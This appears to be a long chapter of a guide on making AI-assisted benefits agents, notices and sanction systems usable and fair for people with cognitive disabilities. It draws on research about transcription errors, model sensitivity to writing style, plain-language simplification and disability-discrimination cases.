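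Some errors leave a sentence that makes sense but means something else. Toyin and colleagues give the example of a speaker who stuttered and meant "I had therapy", which the model with the lowest error rate transcribed as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." In another example, "you're a bully" became "you're bullied." Software may also transcribe self-corrections wrongly. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (2026) found that the software transcribed 93% of "um"s and "uh"s correctly but only 30% to 56% of disfluencies that involved single words, such as a repeated word. If a caller says "six, sixteen", the software may therefore record six, sixteen or sixty.

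Long pauses can also cause the software to lose words or make them up. One Microsoft service stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia, so Mei and colleagues had to switch to a different setting. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues documented the best-known case of invented text in *Careless Whisper* (2024). They ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023, and it invented phrases in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Recordings with more silence were more likely to contain invented phrases. After one speaker described a man rescuing a cat from a tree, Whisper added "That's my daughter." In a benefits call about who lives in the household, those words could result in a nonexistent child being recorded.

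By December 2023, OpenAI had largely fixed the problem in the 187 recordings that had triggered it, and only 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced none on the same recordings. The study is now mostly useful as a warning to check for invented text separately, because an error rate counts an invented mention of a daughter as just three wrong words.

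Suppliers can reduce some of these errors. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) trained Whisper on artificial stuttered speech, which lowered its error rate on stuttered speech without raising it on fluent speech. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60% to 53%, partly because the model stopped switching to other languages. The same instruction did not consistently help Google's Gemini models. A caller whose speech is transcribed with a 53% error rate still needs another way to answer.

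The agent should ask Denise "Was that sixteen, or sixty?" or let her press the numbers on her phone. The usual safeguard is to read the answer back ("You said sixty hours. Is that right?"), but Denise would say yes even if the number was wrong. The agency should also keep the recording for checking disputed answers, since a caseworker can't tell from the transcript alone which words are wrong.

### How writing style changes a model's decision

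Typing avoids these errors, but the way a typed message is presented can still affect an AI's response, as Chen and Xiao found with CV screening. The most detailed evidence on messages comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. They gave the originals and the rewrites to four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

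The table shows five of the rewrites and the results for managing at home. The figures are percentage points above the variation that appeared when the researchers reran the unchanged messages. The last column counts patients whom the model switched to managing at home even though clinicians' answers indicated that they needed more care.

| Rewrite | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
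|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hedged language ("maybe", "I suppose") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Many people with cognitive disabilities write in these ways. Someone with an intellectual disability may misspell words and leave out capitals, and someone who is unsure of their memory may say "maybe" a lot. Gourabathina and colleagues had other patients in mind, such as those with health anxiety or limited English, and used software to produce all the rewrites. Overall accuracy barely changed on these messages, so an agency that checked only accuracy would have missed the shift towards recommending less care.

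Newer studies also found that models are sensitive to how a patient's case is written, but did not confirm the direction of the effect. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that changes in style affected models' recommendations more than those of medical students. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's language became more colourful. Because a rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, the researchers also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the models' accuracy fell by between 1 and 14 points after changes of tone or gender, depending on the model.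 Most of the models recommended too much care, whereas the earlier work had found a shift towards too little. Neither study tested typing errors.

Leading questions can also change a model's answers. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave summaries of clinical trials to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked about the treatment in positive and negative terms, such as "Is X safe?" and "Is X dangerous?" The conclusions agreed 72% of the time, compared with 76% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. The gap was small but grew when the user kept pushing in one direction over several turns. The effect was not significantly larger with plain language than with technical language, which is mildly reassuring for people who write simply.

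The closest evidence to a benefits decision comes from consumer complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and incomes, then asked three AI systems what remedy the person should get. On new complaints, no group's rate of monetary awards differed from another's by more than half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. All three systems responded far more strongly to relevant facts than to style.

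Style matters a good deal to a claimant who loses money because of a phrase, but an average across thousands of people will not reveal this. An agency could therefore wrongly conclude from the first result that style doesn't matter. The same caution applies to *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), which found that spelling errors hardly changed the average score from an automated scoring system until about 30% of the characters were wrong. That is good evidence that spelling errors don't lower everyone's score, but some individual scores could still have risen while others fell, leaving the average almost unchanged.

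As a possible fix, Priest tested rewriting every message in one plain style before the decision. This removed about nine-tenths of the education and income gaps in one system, but it reversed two gaps in another and did not make individual decisions more stable. Rewriting can also alter the facts. Of the two models Priest used to check the rewrites, one flagged changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. Decisions varied even when neither model found a problem.

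Denise's agency can avoid much of this by giving the model less to decide. The model reads "i do 4 days now maybe since easter" and fills in two fields, days per week and start date, marking the date as uncertain. Ordinary software then applies the benefit rules to the fields, so Denise's spelling can affect her payment only if the model fills in a field wrongly. Matched-pair tests, described later, can measure how often that happens. The agency keeps her original message next to the fields. Because she wrote "maybe", the agent asks about the date again: "You now work 4 days a week. Did that start before Easter or after Easter?"

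## Giving instructions that people can follow

Once the agency knows that Denise works sixteen hours a week, its agent still has to tell her which changes to report during the coming year. In the original call, the agent read out a list and asked whether she had understood, and she said yes. The agency needs instructions she can follow and a better way to check whether she understands them.

### The W3C's advice

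The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* in 2021. It tells designers to use familiar controls and easy words, prevent mistakes, avoid relying on memory, make human help easy to reach, and test with disabled people. Its design patterns include examples of what to use and what to avoid, which a team can often turn into tests.

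W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* recommends separating each step, including the steps that seem obvious, and putting conditions in an if/then table. "Send us your payslips" leaves out finding the payslips, photographing them, opening the link and pressing send, and Denise could get stuck at any of these steps.

Spoken instructions put more strain on memory than written ones. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026) recommends saying "to speak to a nurse", pausing, and then saying "press 2", because a caller who hears the number first has to remember it while working out what it is for. Some people can hold only two or three items in mind. Denise's agent should therefore pause after reading out each reportable change and send her the list in writing.

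This guidance is optional, and a website can meet the W3C's formal standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), without following it. The evidence for it is also thinner than its detail suggests. According to the voice module, an early draft, tests with the general population have shown that its solutions make voice systems easier to use, but researchers have tried only some of them with people who have cognitive disabilities.

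### Repeated questions and memory tests

WCAG has three levels, from A, the minimum, to AAA. Version 2.2 added two criteria that matter to Denise.

W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.7 Redundant Entry (Level A)* explains that when people have to give the same information twice in one process, the site must fill it in the second time or let them select it, unless re-entry is essential, protects security, or replaces information that is no longer valid. The browser's autocomplete doesn't count, because the site itself has to supply the information. The criterion doesn't apply between sessions, so the chat agent could ask Denise for her employer's address every June and still comply.

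This criterion could conflict with asking Denise twice about her working days to check her answer. If the chat window filled in her first answer, the second question would not check anything. Buttons marked "3 days" and "4 days" probably comply, because she can select her earlier answer.

Accessible Authentication, at Level AA, limits what a site can demand at login. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines a cognitive function test as a task that makes people remember, manipulate or transcribe information. A login step can include one only if the site also does at least one of the following:

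- It offers another method without such a test.
- It allows help, such as a password manager or pasting.
- It only asks the person to recognise objects.
- It only asks the person to identify a picture or other non-text content that they gave the site.

A password is therefore acceptable if a password manager can fill it in, and a one-time code is acceptable if the person can paste it. A site fails if it blocks pasting, asks for the first, third and fifth characters of a password, or requires a sum or a puzzle, unless it offers another way in. The rule also covers account recovery. A test that asks people to pick out photographs with cars in them passes, although the W3C advises against it. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* removes that exception.

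The criterion doesn't cover opening an account, so it wouldn't apply to the questions about past addresses that kept a San Francisco attorney's clients from creating Social Security accounts. Neither criterion covers phone calls. The American rule for state and local government websites uses version 2.1, which contains neither criterion. The W3C's explanations of both criteria rely on reasoning about memory and fatigue and cite no trials. Even so, it is hard to see how remembering a password could be an essential requirement of a benefit.

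The agency could apply the same principle to its calls by sending Denise a notification that she confirms with her fingerprint. A caseworker would check the identity of people without a smartphone. Denise might also approve a fraudster's request, so this confirmation alone should not be enough to change where her payments go.

### The evidence on Easy Read

Easy Read has no agreed standard. Besides simple wording and pictures, most versions use large print and white space, according to *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?*, a paper on Australian practice. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found references to 20 different guidance documents. Half of the studies included seven or fewer people with intellectual disabilities.

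People with intellectual disabilities generally valued Easy Read, and some reported more confidence and better understanding. But none of the studies showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge that was clearly due to the format. The review describes four experiments:

| Experiment | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rowlands (2015) | More correct answers with Easy Read, and more again with someone explaining it | Explanation lowered scores in 17% of cases |
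| Wilson and others (2018) | Better knowledge, which lasted six months | Supporters helped during and after the study |
| Buell and others (2020) | No significant benefit, with or without a supporter | Participants' language ability predicted their results better |
| Dam and others | All answers correct with help | No test beforehand |

Buell's randomised trial is the strongest evidence against Easy Read, but it may have tested a weak version. Her team benchmarked its material against existing leaflets, which had an average reading age of 13 to 14. Other research suggests a reading age of about 8. The trial's findings may therefore apply more to the Easy Read that services usually produce than to a good version.

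The review covers health information, and nobody should assume that Easy Read would work better in a benefits notice. Denise's agency should still offer Easy Read, because people want it and it costs little, but it can't treat sending an Easy Read notice as proof that Denise understood it.

### Text simplified by language models

A language model can simplify a notice in seconds, but the studies that tested such simplified texts with people who have intellectual disabilities are small. In *MTCAI* (2026), five adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities compared medical reports with versions that an AI tool had rewritten at about the level of a seven-year-old's schoolbook. All five preferred the rewritten reports. The researchers also reported better comprehension, based on qualitative findings, not test scores.

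Redmon (2026), in *An Investigation Of The Impact Of Using Artificial Intelligence*, measured comprehension by asking school students to write down what they remembered from science and social studies passages. The 11 stronger readers did significantly better with AI-adapted passages, but the five weakest did not improve significantly. Five students are too few to rule out a benefit, but an agency shouldn't assume that simpler text will help the people who find reading hardest.

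The largest trial, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 4,563 adults from the general population to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. For legal texts the gain was 3.5 percentage points. Readers of simplified text were also more confident, including about legal texts, even though more than half of their answers were still wrong. Claimants who misunderstand a rule but feel sure of it have little reason to phone and check.

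Models also change what a text means. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN, 2025) tested several models and found that all of them made big mistakes. When its staff asked for a simpler version of a text about autistic people's rights, one model added sentences about rare and amazing talents. ASAN wants organisations to stop using generative AI for plain-language texts and to pay disabled people to write and edit them. Its statement doesn't name the models or count their errors, and current models may make fewer. An agency that uses a model for the first draft can still pay people with intellectual disabilities to review it.

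Legal conditions are especially easy to lose when text is simplified. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette et al., 2025) introduced a collection of French insurance clauses paired with simplified versions. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) reanalysed five law students' ratings of 297 of these pairs, with simplified versions written by GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. The most common error was omission. The students' ratings were at least six points apart on a ten-point scale for 63% of the pairs, so one lawyer's approval may not be enough.

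### Why a readability score is not enough

Agencies often check a notice with a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"You must tell us if your pay goes up" has nine words of one syllable each, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is −0.28, which means it is very easy to read. "You may tell us if your pay goes up" gets the same score, although it removes the duty. Deleting an exception from an instruction often improves the score.

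The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the text. In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, patients found AI-rewritten letters easier, but only one readability index improved significantly, probably because the explanations made sentences longer. Wilson and colleagues add that researchers developed these formulas for people without intellectual disabilities. A poor score can still be a useful reminder to check for long words.

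Software that compares the meaning of two texts also has trouble with legal conditions. Baral made 373 small changes to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may", and ran them through 13 scoring methods. On a scale from an unrelated sentence to an identical one, the scores from seven widely used similarity measures fell by only 2% to 4%. A language model used as a judge gave the altered sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. It gave lower scores when a duty became an option (4.72) than when an option became a duty (8.02), though the second mistake could lead Denise to believe she had broken a rule that doesn't exist.

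The best method, which checks whether each sentence logically follows from the other, lowered its score by 67% of the gap. Baral recommends using such tools to choose which clauses a person should review first, but never to approve a text. An agency has good reason to be careful, since in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the airline was liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the company's rules.

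### The notice before and after

This invented notice tells Denise which changes to report. The letters mark the legal conditions for reviewers and would not appear in her copy. The original reads:

> (A) The recipient must notify the Agency of (B) any change in the composition of the household and (C) any change of more than two hours in the recipient's usual weekly hours of paid employment, (D) except a change in hours expected to last less than four weeks. (E) The recipient must notify the Agency within fourteen calendar days after the change takes effect, (F) by telephone, by chat or in writing. (G) The Agency may recover any overpayment resulting from a failure to notify, (H) unless the recipient had good cause for that failure.

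The revised version reads:

> **Changes you must tell us about**
>
> You must tell us if: (A)
>
> - The people who live in your home change. For example, someone moves in, moves out, is born or dies. (B)
> - Your usual hours in paid jobs go above 18 a week or below 14 a week. Add up all your jobs. (C)
>
> You do not have to tell us about a change in your hours if you think it will last less than 4 weeks. (D)
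>
> Tell us within 14 days after the change starts. Weekends count. For example, if the change starts on Monday 1 June, tell us by Monday 15 June. (E)
>
> You can call us, use chat or write to us. (F)
>
> If you do not tell us, we may pay you too much. We can get that money back from you. (G)
>
> We cannot do this if you had a good reason for not telling us. (H)

The revised notice is longer because it explains more and keeps all eight conditions. Rewording could easily change the meaning of several of them. "Someone moves in or out" leaves out births and deaths, which (B) includes. In (H), "we may not do this" could mean either that the agency isn't allowed to or that it hasn't decided. "Good cause" may also have a settled legal meaning, so a lawyer has to confirm that "a good reason" means the same thing.

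Under condition (C), Denise doesn't have to compare two numbers, because software has calculated the limits of 14 and 18 from her sixteen hours. If her file still listed twelve hours, the notice would give her the wrong limits.

Baral's six main kinds of edit make a good checklist for the final comparison:

| What can change | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty or option | You must tell us | You can tell us |
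| Who is bound | We can get money back from you | You can get money back from us |
| Negative | You do not have to tell us | You have to tell us |
| Amount | Within 14 days | Within 140 days |
| Scope | Add up all your jobs | Add up some of your jobs |
| Order in time | After the change starts | Before the change starts |

A reviewer who hasn't seen the original should also list the conditions in the revised notice. If the reviewer lists only seven, the agency can compare the list with the original to find what is missing.

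### Talking down to adults

An accurate, easy-to-read notice can still be written as if Denise were a child. "Well done for reading this! Now let's be good and tell us about any changes" is clear enough, but nobody would send it to a 34-year-old accountant. It is insulting whether or not Denise understands it, and it may put her off reading the next notice. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which some people with intellectual disabilities said Easy Read material belonged "in the bin".

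Language models may make this worse. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports on a study in which five popular models wrote about 25,000 stories, half of them about people with intellectual disabilities. The models consistently portrayed those people as dependent, childlike and in need of supervision. The study looked at stories rather than notices, but ASAN found a similar problem with plain language. It says models write plain language as though only children read at that level. This is another reason to tell the model "use short sentences" rather than "write for someone with an intellectual disability".

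Condescension might also lead a writer to leave out condition (H) because it seems too complicated for Denise, who would then not know that she can challenge a demand for money. Reviewers should look for praise, pet names, cheerful exclamation marks, sentences addressed to Carol instead of Denise, and missing rights. The agency should ask adults with intellectual disabilities whether they understand the notice and whether they would be happy to receive it.

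### Checking understanding with teach-back

Teach-back means asking a person to say in their own words what they will do, to check that the explanation worked. It comes from health care, where a nurse might use it before a patient goes home with new tablets. An agency would have to test whether it works when an AI agent does the asking. The agent could proceed as follows:

1. Explain one rule.
2. Say that the check is on the explanation: "I want to make sure I said that clearly."
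3. Ask what the person would do in a particular situation.
4. If the answer is wrong or doesn't come, explain the rule differently and ask about a new situation.
5. If that fails too, pass the person to a caseworker.

Step 2 matters because teach-back can feel like an exam, especially to someone who has sat through many assessments and whose income depends on the agency. The agent should check only the rule about hours, because it is the one most likely to cost Denise money. She should have the notice in front of her, as she would in real life. In the trial by Guidroz and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to about nine points when readers couldn't look back at the text.

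People can also give a correct answer by repeating an instruction they don't understand. If the agent asks what Denise has to report, she can say "if my hours go above 18" without knowing what it means for her. So the agent asks, "Your boss wants you to work four hours every Saturday as well, from now on. What would you do?" The notice doesn't use those words, so she has to connect them with the rule herself. "I'd ring you" is a good answer.

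Denise may have learned only that ringing is always the right answer. To check, the agent could ask whether she would ring about covering one Saturday for a sick colleague, which she doesn't have to report. If she says yes, the agent should not correct her, because an unnecessary call does her no harm and correcting her might discourage her from ringing when she needs to.

Some people, particularly after a stroke, understand a rule but can't put it into words. They could choose between two answers on a screen, although a guess would be right half the time. The language model that marks the answers can also make mistakes, so the agency should have people check a sample of its decisions against the recordings.

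Denise may answer correctly in June and still forget the rule by October, when the garden centre offers her more shifts for the Christmas season. The agency should send reminders during the year. It should also not use the teach-back result when deciding later whether she had good cause for missing a deadline, since the recording shows only what she understood that afternoon.

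## Enforcing rules without punishing the disability

Even with reminders, Denise may eventually miss a deadline, contradict herself or break a rule. An enforcement system can usually detect this but rarely has information about why it happened, and the same record can have an innocent or a dishonest cause.

| What the system records | Innocent cause | Dishonest cause |
|---|---|---|
| No reply within ten days | The claimant was in hospital or didn't understand the date | She is avoiding questions about her income |
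| Two answers that conflict | She said yes to both questions | She forgot which lie she told |
| An exam candidate keeps looking away from the screen | He concentrates better that way | He is reading hidden notes |
| A missed appointment with a parole officer | He lost track of the day | He is hiding something |

A system that penalises everyone in the first column will punish some people for their disability.

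### A check to run before any sanction

A sanction is any penalty for not following a rule, such as a stopped payment, a closed claim or a report to a court. Before imposing one, an organisation should answer five questions in this order:

1. *Is the record correct?* The letter went to the right address, the agency rang when it had promised to, and the transcript matches the recording.
2. *Could the person understand the rule?* They received it in a form they could follow, and it told them what to do and by when.
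3. *Could the person comply?* They were well enough, had the documents or could get them, and could use the channel the agency required.
4. *Did the agency offer help the person could use?* It also delivered any accommodation it had already agreed to.
5. *Can the agency reverse the penalty before it does lasting harm?*

If the answer to any of the first four questions is "no" or "we don't know", the agency should fix the problem and give the person another chance. The order matters because nobody can judge whether a claimant could have complied with a letter that went to her old flat. Reversibility comes last because it affects which penalty to use. An agency that can't undo a closure could hold the payments instead and release them when the information arrives.

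Most software treats a blank field as proof that the person had no excuse, so the biggest change is to treat it as unknown and stop. This also goes further than US law, which generally expects the disabled person to ask for an accommodation.

Software can find returned mail, compare call times with a claimant's working hours and confirm that the agency delivered the agreed arrangements, without needing the details of those arrangements. It can also cancel a sanction by itself. Only a person with authority should impose one, because a wrongly imposed sanction can leave the claimant unable to pay her rent, a more serious harm than the delay the agency usually faces when a sanction is wrongly cancelled.

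Under this check, the agency can still penalise a disabled claimant like anyone else if she understood the rule, had usable help and could have followed it, but chose not to.

### Indiana's "failure to cooperate" notices

Indiana began automating its welfare system in 2006, replacing much of local caseworkers' work with call centres, online forms and scanned documents. The system processed paperwork by fixed rules and did not use AI in the modern sense. Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the state denied more than a million applications over three years, 54% more than in the previous three.

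Applicants had to prove eligibility with as many as 20 to 30 documents, such as bank statements and utility bills. According to the ACLU, whose Indiana affiliate sued the state, a single missing document meant rejection, and some rejection letters went to the wrong address. The letters cited failure to cooperate but didn't identify the missing document, so even applicants who understood the letter couldn't tell what to send.

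Sheila Perdue had received food stamps and Medicaid for years when Indiana told her to renew through a phone interview. Quimbee's *Perdue v. Gargano*, a case summary for law students, says she has severe nerve damage in both ears and asked for an in-person interview because she had trouble hearing the call. She believed she had done her best to provide everything the agency wanted, according to the ACLU of Indiana's *Indiana Supreme Court ruling provides neediest Hoosiers*. Months later she received a notice ending her benefits for failure to cooperate. Perdue's disability is not cognitive, but the ACLU of Indiana says that people with severe mental and intellectual disabilities received the same notices and had no safeguards to help them comply.

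In *Perdue v. Gargano*, Dickson (2012) wrote for the Indiana Supreme Court that the denial notices did not explain enough and that Perdue was entitled to reasonable accommodation. The ruling on the notices rested on the constitutional right to due process, so it also protected applicants without disabilities. The state later changed its intake process.

The court also ruled that Indiana could deny food stamps to an applicant who fails to cooperate. The plaintiffs had argued that federal rules allowed this only when someone *refuses* to cooperate, and Justia's *Perdue v. Gargano* records that the trial court had agreed with them on food stamps. An agency therefore can't count on the courts to distinguish people who refuse to comply from those who are unable to. Its software needs separate codes for "nothing received", "incomplete" and "refused", and only a caseworker who has spoken to the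 claimant should be able to enter "refused".

### The claimant who stopped a call to get help

People can make the same mistake without automation. In May 2026, two groups that represent benefit claimants surveyed advocates about the Social Security Administration and received 187 responses. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates, includes an account from a representative in Berkeley, California.

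In February, a local office phoned the representative's client for a final review before starting his payments. The client felt he needed a payee to manage his benefits, and he ended the call halfway through because he wanted either a payee or his attorney on the line. The representative arranged another call for April, but it never came. When the representative tried to reschedule, the office said that the client had completed his review in February and that it had denied his claim because he hadn't provided information it requested. The client hadn't known the office wanted anything. A different office then scheduled the appointment the representative had been asking for, to take place in July.

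This account gives only one side, and a single case can't show how often such denials happen. But the missed April call was probably not unusual, since 120 respondents reported that clients had trouble receiving scheduled calls from the agency.

The staff in this case were human, but three ordinary software rules would produce the same result. One marks a call as complete when it ends, another marks every unanswered question as "information not provided", and the third denies the claim when the deadline passes. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but together they treat a request for help as a refusal to answer.

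An automated system needs a separate status for interrupted calls. When a caller says "I want my sister here" and hangs up, the system should save the answers so far, pause the deadline and book another call. If the agency misses that call, the deadline should stay paused. The caller may have recognised the limits of his own understanding and sensibly asked for help. If he is denied for doing so, he learns to bluff through the next call.

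### Idaho's secret budget formula

Applicants in Indiana didn't know which document the state wanted, and adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho didn't know how the state had calculated their budgets for care and support at home. Idaho's Medicaid programme set each person's budget with a formula. Around 2011 many people's budgets fell sharply, and the state's notices didn't explain why. Idaho at first refused to disclose the formula, which it treated as a trade secret.

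The ACLU of Idaho's class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced the state to reveal how the formula worked. It was a statistical calculation in a spreadsheet, not AI. The state had built it from past records but discarded about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula cut people's budgets arbitrarily and violated due process. In a settlement approved the following year, the state agreed to develop a replacement.

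The people affected by the Idaho cuts hadn't broken a rule, so the cuts weren't sanctions. They are relevant because the first step in the check is to establish whether the record is correct, and an agency can't do that if its staff can't see how the software reached a figure. Before a benefits agency accuses Denise of underreporting her income, a caseworker should be able to work out the disputed amount by hand from her payslips and explain the difference to her in two or three sentences. If the supplier's contract keeps the calculation secret, the caseworker can't do this and the agency shouldn't penalise Denise.

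### Exam software that flags movement and gaze

Exam-monitoring software often uses AI, unlike the systems in Indiana and Idaho. It analyses webcam video of people taking exams at home and flags behaviour such as looking away, leaving the frame or making noise. Many universities and licensing bodies adopted it in 2020.

In *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students* (2020), Lydia X. Z. Brown of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the software could flag students with tics, students with ADHD who move around, and autistic students who rock or look away. Brown inferred this from how the software works and did not measure how often it happens. The general risk of false accusations is well documented. The software used for California's bar exam in October 2020 flagged about a third of the candidates, and human reviewers cleared most of them.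 The bar did not publish the results by disability.

The software may also miss cheating. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues had 30 computer science students take a monitored test and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. The experiment was small, the students asked to cheat were technically skilled, and products have changed since. But more accurate gaze tracking would only show more precisely where a candidate was looking, without showing why.

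The essential requirement of an exam is that candidates do their own work, and a steady gaze is only a customary sign that they are doing so. A candidate with a tic disorder could take the exam with a human invigilator who knows about the tics, or answer questions about the work afterwards. If the exam body has agreed to such an arrangement, the person reviewing the flags must be able to see it. Otherwise the candidate has to defend himself against an accusation that the exam body could have predicted. Holding his result for a few days while somebody checks is reversible, but reporting him for misconduct may not be, even if the report is later withdrawn.

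### The ruling on parole in Washington, D.C.

The strongest legal support for asking these questions early comes from a case about people on parole and supervised release in Washington, D.C. They serve part of a sentence in the community and must follow conditions such as attending appointments and taking drug tests. The two federal agencies that run the system, the US Parole Commission and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, can punish "technical" violations, which involve no new crime, with penalties that include prison.

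William Mathis and Kennedy Davis brought the case in May 2024. According to the ACLU of D.C., which represents them, Mathis, a 70-year-old veteran with heart failure, went to jail for missing appointments on days when he was being treated in hospital. The agencies then released him on the same conditions. Davis has chronic pain from burns, as well as anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The ACLU says the agencies had him arrested after he had been out of contact with his officer for less than two weeks, although he had taken and passed every drug test. He served 12 months for technical violations and missed an operation he needed.

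In 2021 or 2022, 10% of all people on supervision faced proceedings for purely technical violations, compared with 18% of those whom the supervision agency classified as having a mental disability. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Remedy for Suing Federal Government for Disability Discrimination Outside of Employment* (2024) reports that this group made up 17% of people on supervision but 30% of those facing discipline. The rate for everyone else was therefore about 8%, less than half the rate for people with a mental disability. These figures don't prove that disability caused the difference, since people with mental illness may also have more appointments to miss.

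The agencies argued that other factors had contributed to the men's violations. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). He held that the men had a valid claim from "the moment their disabilities made it harder for them" than for others to take part in supervision without accommodation. They didn't have to prove that disability was the only cause of their imprisonment. He ordered the agencies to assess what each man needed and provide it. Mathis died the same month. In February 2025 the judge let the case continue on behalf of everyone on supervision in D.C. who needs an accommodation.

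According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Disability Rights*, the court ruled in September 2026 that the whole system discriminates against people with disabilities. The agencies had broken Section 504, the law that applies to federal programmes, by not considering accommodations. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the ACLU of D.C. had argued in June that occasional, improvised accommodations were not enough, and they wanted the agencies to have a system for finding out what people need. The changes they want are modest. ACLU's *Mathis v. United States Parole Commission* lists plain-language explanations of the rules, appointment reminders, help with transport and flexible scheduling.

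The 2024 case was about decisions by human officials, but its reasoning should apply to automated supervision. Suppose an app tells people on parole to check in by taking a photo within ten minutes of an alert, and reports anyone who doesn't. A man with a brain injury often misses the alert because he has forgotten what the sound means. An officer reviews each report and dismisses the ones about him. He may still have a claim, because his disability made it harder to take part in supervision and nobody offered him another way to check in. Human review at the end probably isn't enough. The agency needs to ask what people can manage before the app starts sending alerts, and ask again when someone misses several.

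People with disabilities must also be able to use the process for requesting an accommodation. *Armstrong, et al v. Newsom, et al* (2024), a case about prisoners and parolees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites findings from 1999 that the parole board gave prisoners who couldn't read print no material in other formats, including the forms for requesting an accommodation. These prisoners had to ask other prisoners for help, which exposed personal information and put them at risk. An app that hides its accommodation request behind five menus would fail its users in the same way.

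Other courts don't have to follow the D.C. ruling, and people supervised by a state may struggle to bring a similar case. The law article *Disability Rights on Probation and Parole* describes several barriers in federal court, including limits on challenging state criminal decisions and on winning damages from states. Someone who goes to prison because an app misread a disability may therefore get no remedy afterwards, which is a strong reason to run the check first.

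### Whether leniency invites fraud or unfairness

Agencies reasonably worry that some claimants may miss deadlines on purpose if they learn that a missed deadline leads to another phone call, and that claimants who met the deadline may wonder why others got longer. Both worries are easier to assess when the agency distinguishes changing how someone shows compliance from exempting them from the rule.

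| Rule | Change in how someone shows compliance | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agency what you earn | Send payslips instead of answering by phone | Renew without any check on income |
| Reply within ten days | Reply within three weeks, after a call at an agreed time | Never have to reply |
| Stay in touch with your parole officer | Phone from the hospital | Have no contact |
| Do your own work in the exam | Take it with a human invigilator | Take it unsupervised |

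The changes in the middle column leave the rule in place, and some, such as sending payslips, make it harder to break. The exemptions would usually defeat the rule's purpose, and an agency can normally refuse them as fundamental alterations.

If the agency extends its limit from ten days to three weeks, a dishonest claimant who is no longer eligible can collect 11 more days of benefit. The agency can limit that loss by recovering the money, checking wage records and having a caseworker decide after a second missed date. Nobody needs to fake a disability to get the extension, because the agency offers it without asking for a diagnosis.

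Strict deadlines are also a poor way to find fraud. A careful fraudster returns the form on time with a false figure. Many people who return it late or incomplete are ill, confused or caring for somebody, so closing their claims may reduce spending without reducing fraud much.

The fairness objection depends on whether people are competing. No other claimant loses anything if Denise replies on day 18. In an exam that ranks candidates by how much they finish, extra time could give someone an advantage, and the exam body has to decide whether speed is part of what it is testing. For a benefits agency, the simplest answer is often to give everyone three weeks.

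### Running the check on Denise's claim

Suppose the agency had run the check on day ten, the day before its agent closed Denise's claim.

*The record.* The agent did ring twice and send the chat message, so the log is accurate. It supports "no reply" but not "refused".

*Understanding.* The agency has no evidence that Denise understood the message or knew that her claim would close. The check could stop here, but the remaining answers help a caseworker decide what to do next.

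*Ability to comply.* Her file lists a job at the garden centre, and both calls came during the day. She could probably answer an evening call. She has payslips and could photograph them with Carol's help.

*Help.* The agency offered none, because its agent transfers people to a caseworker only if they ask.

*Reversibility.* If the agency closes the claim, Denise has to apply again, and she may fall behind on her rent before the new claim starts. Back payments wouldn't remove the late fees or the worry.

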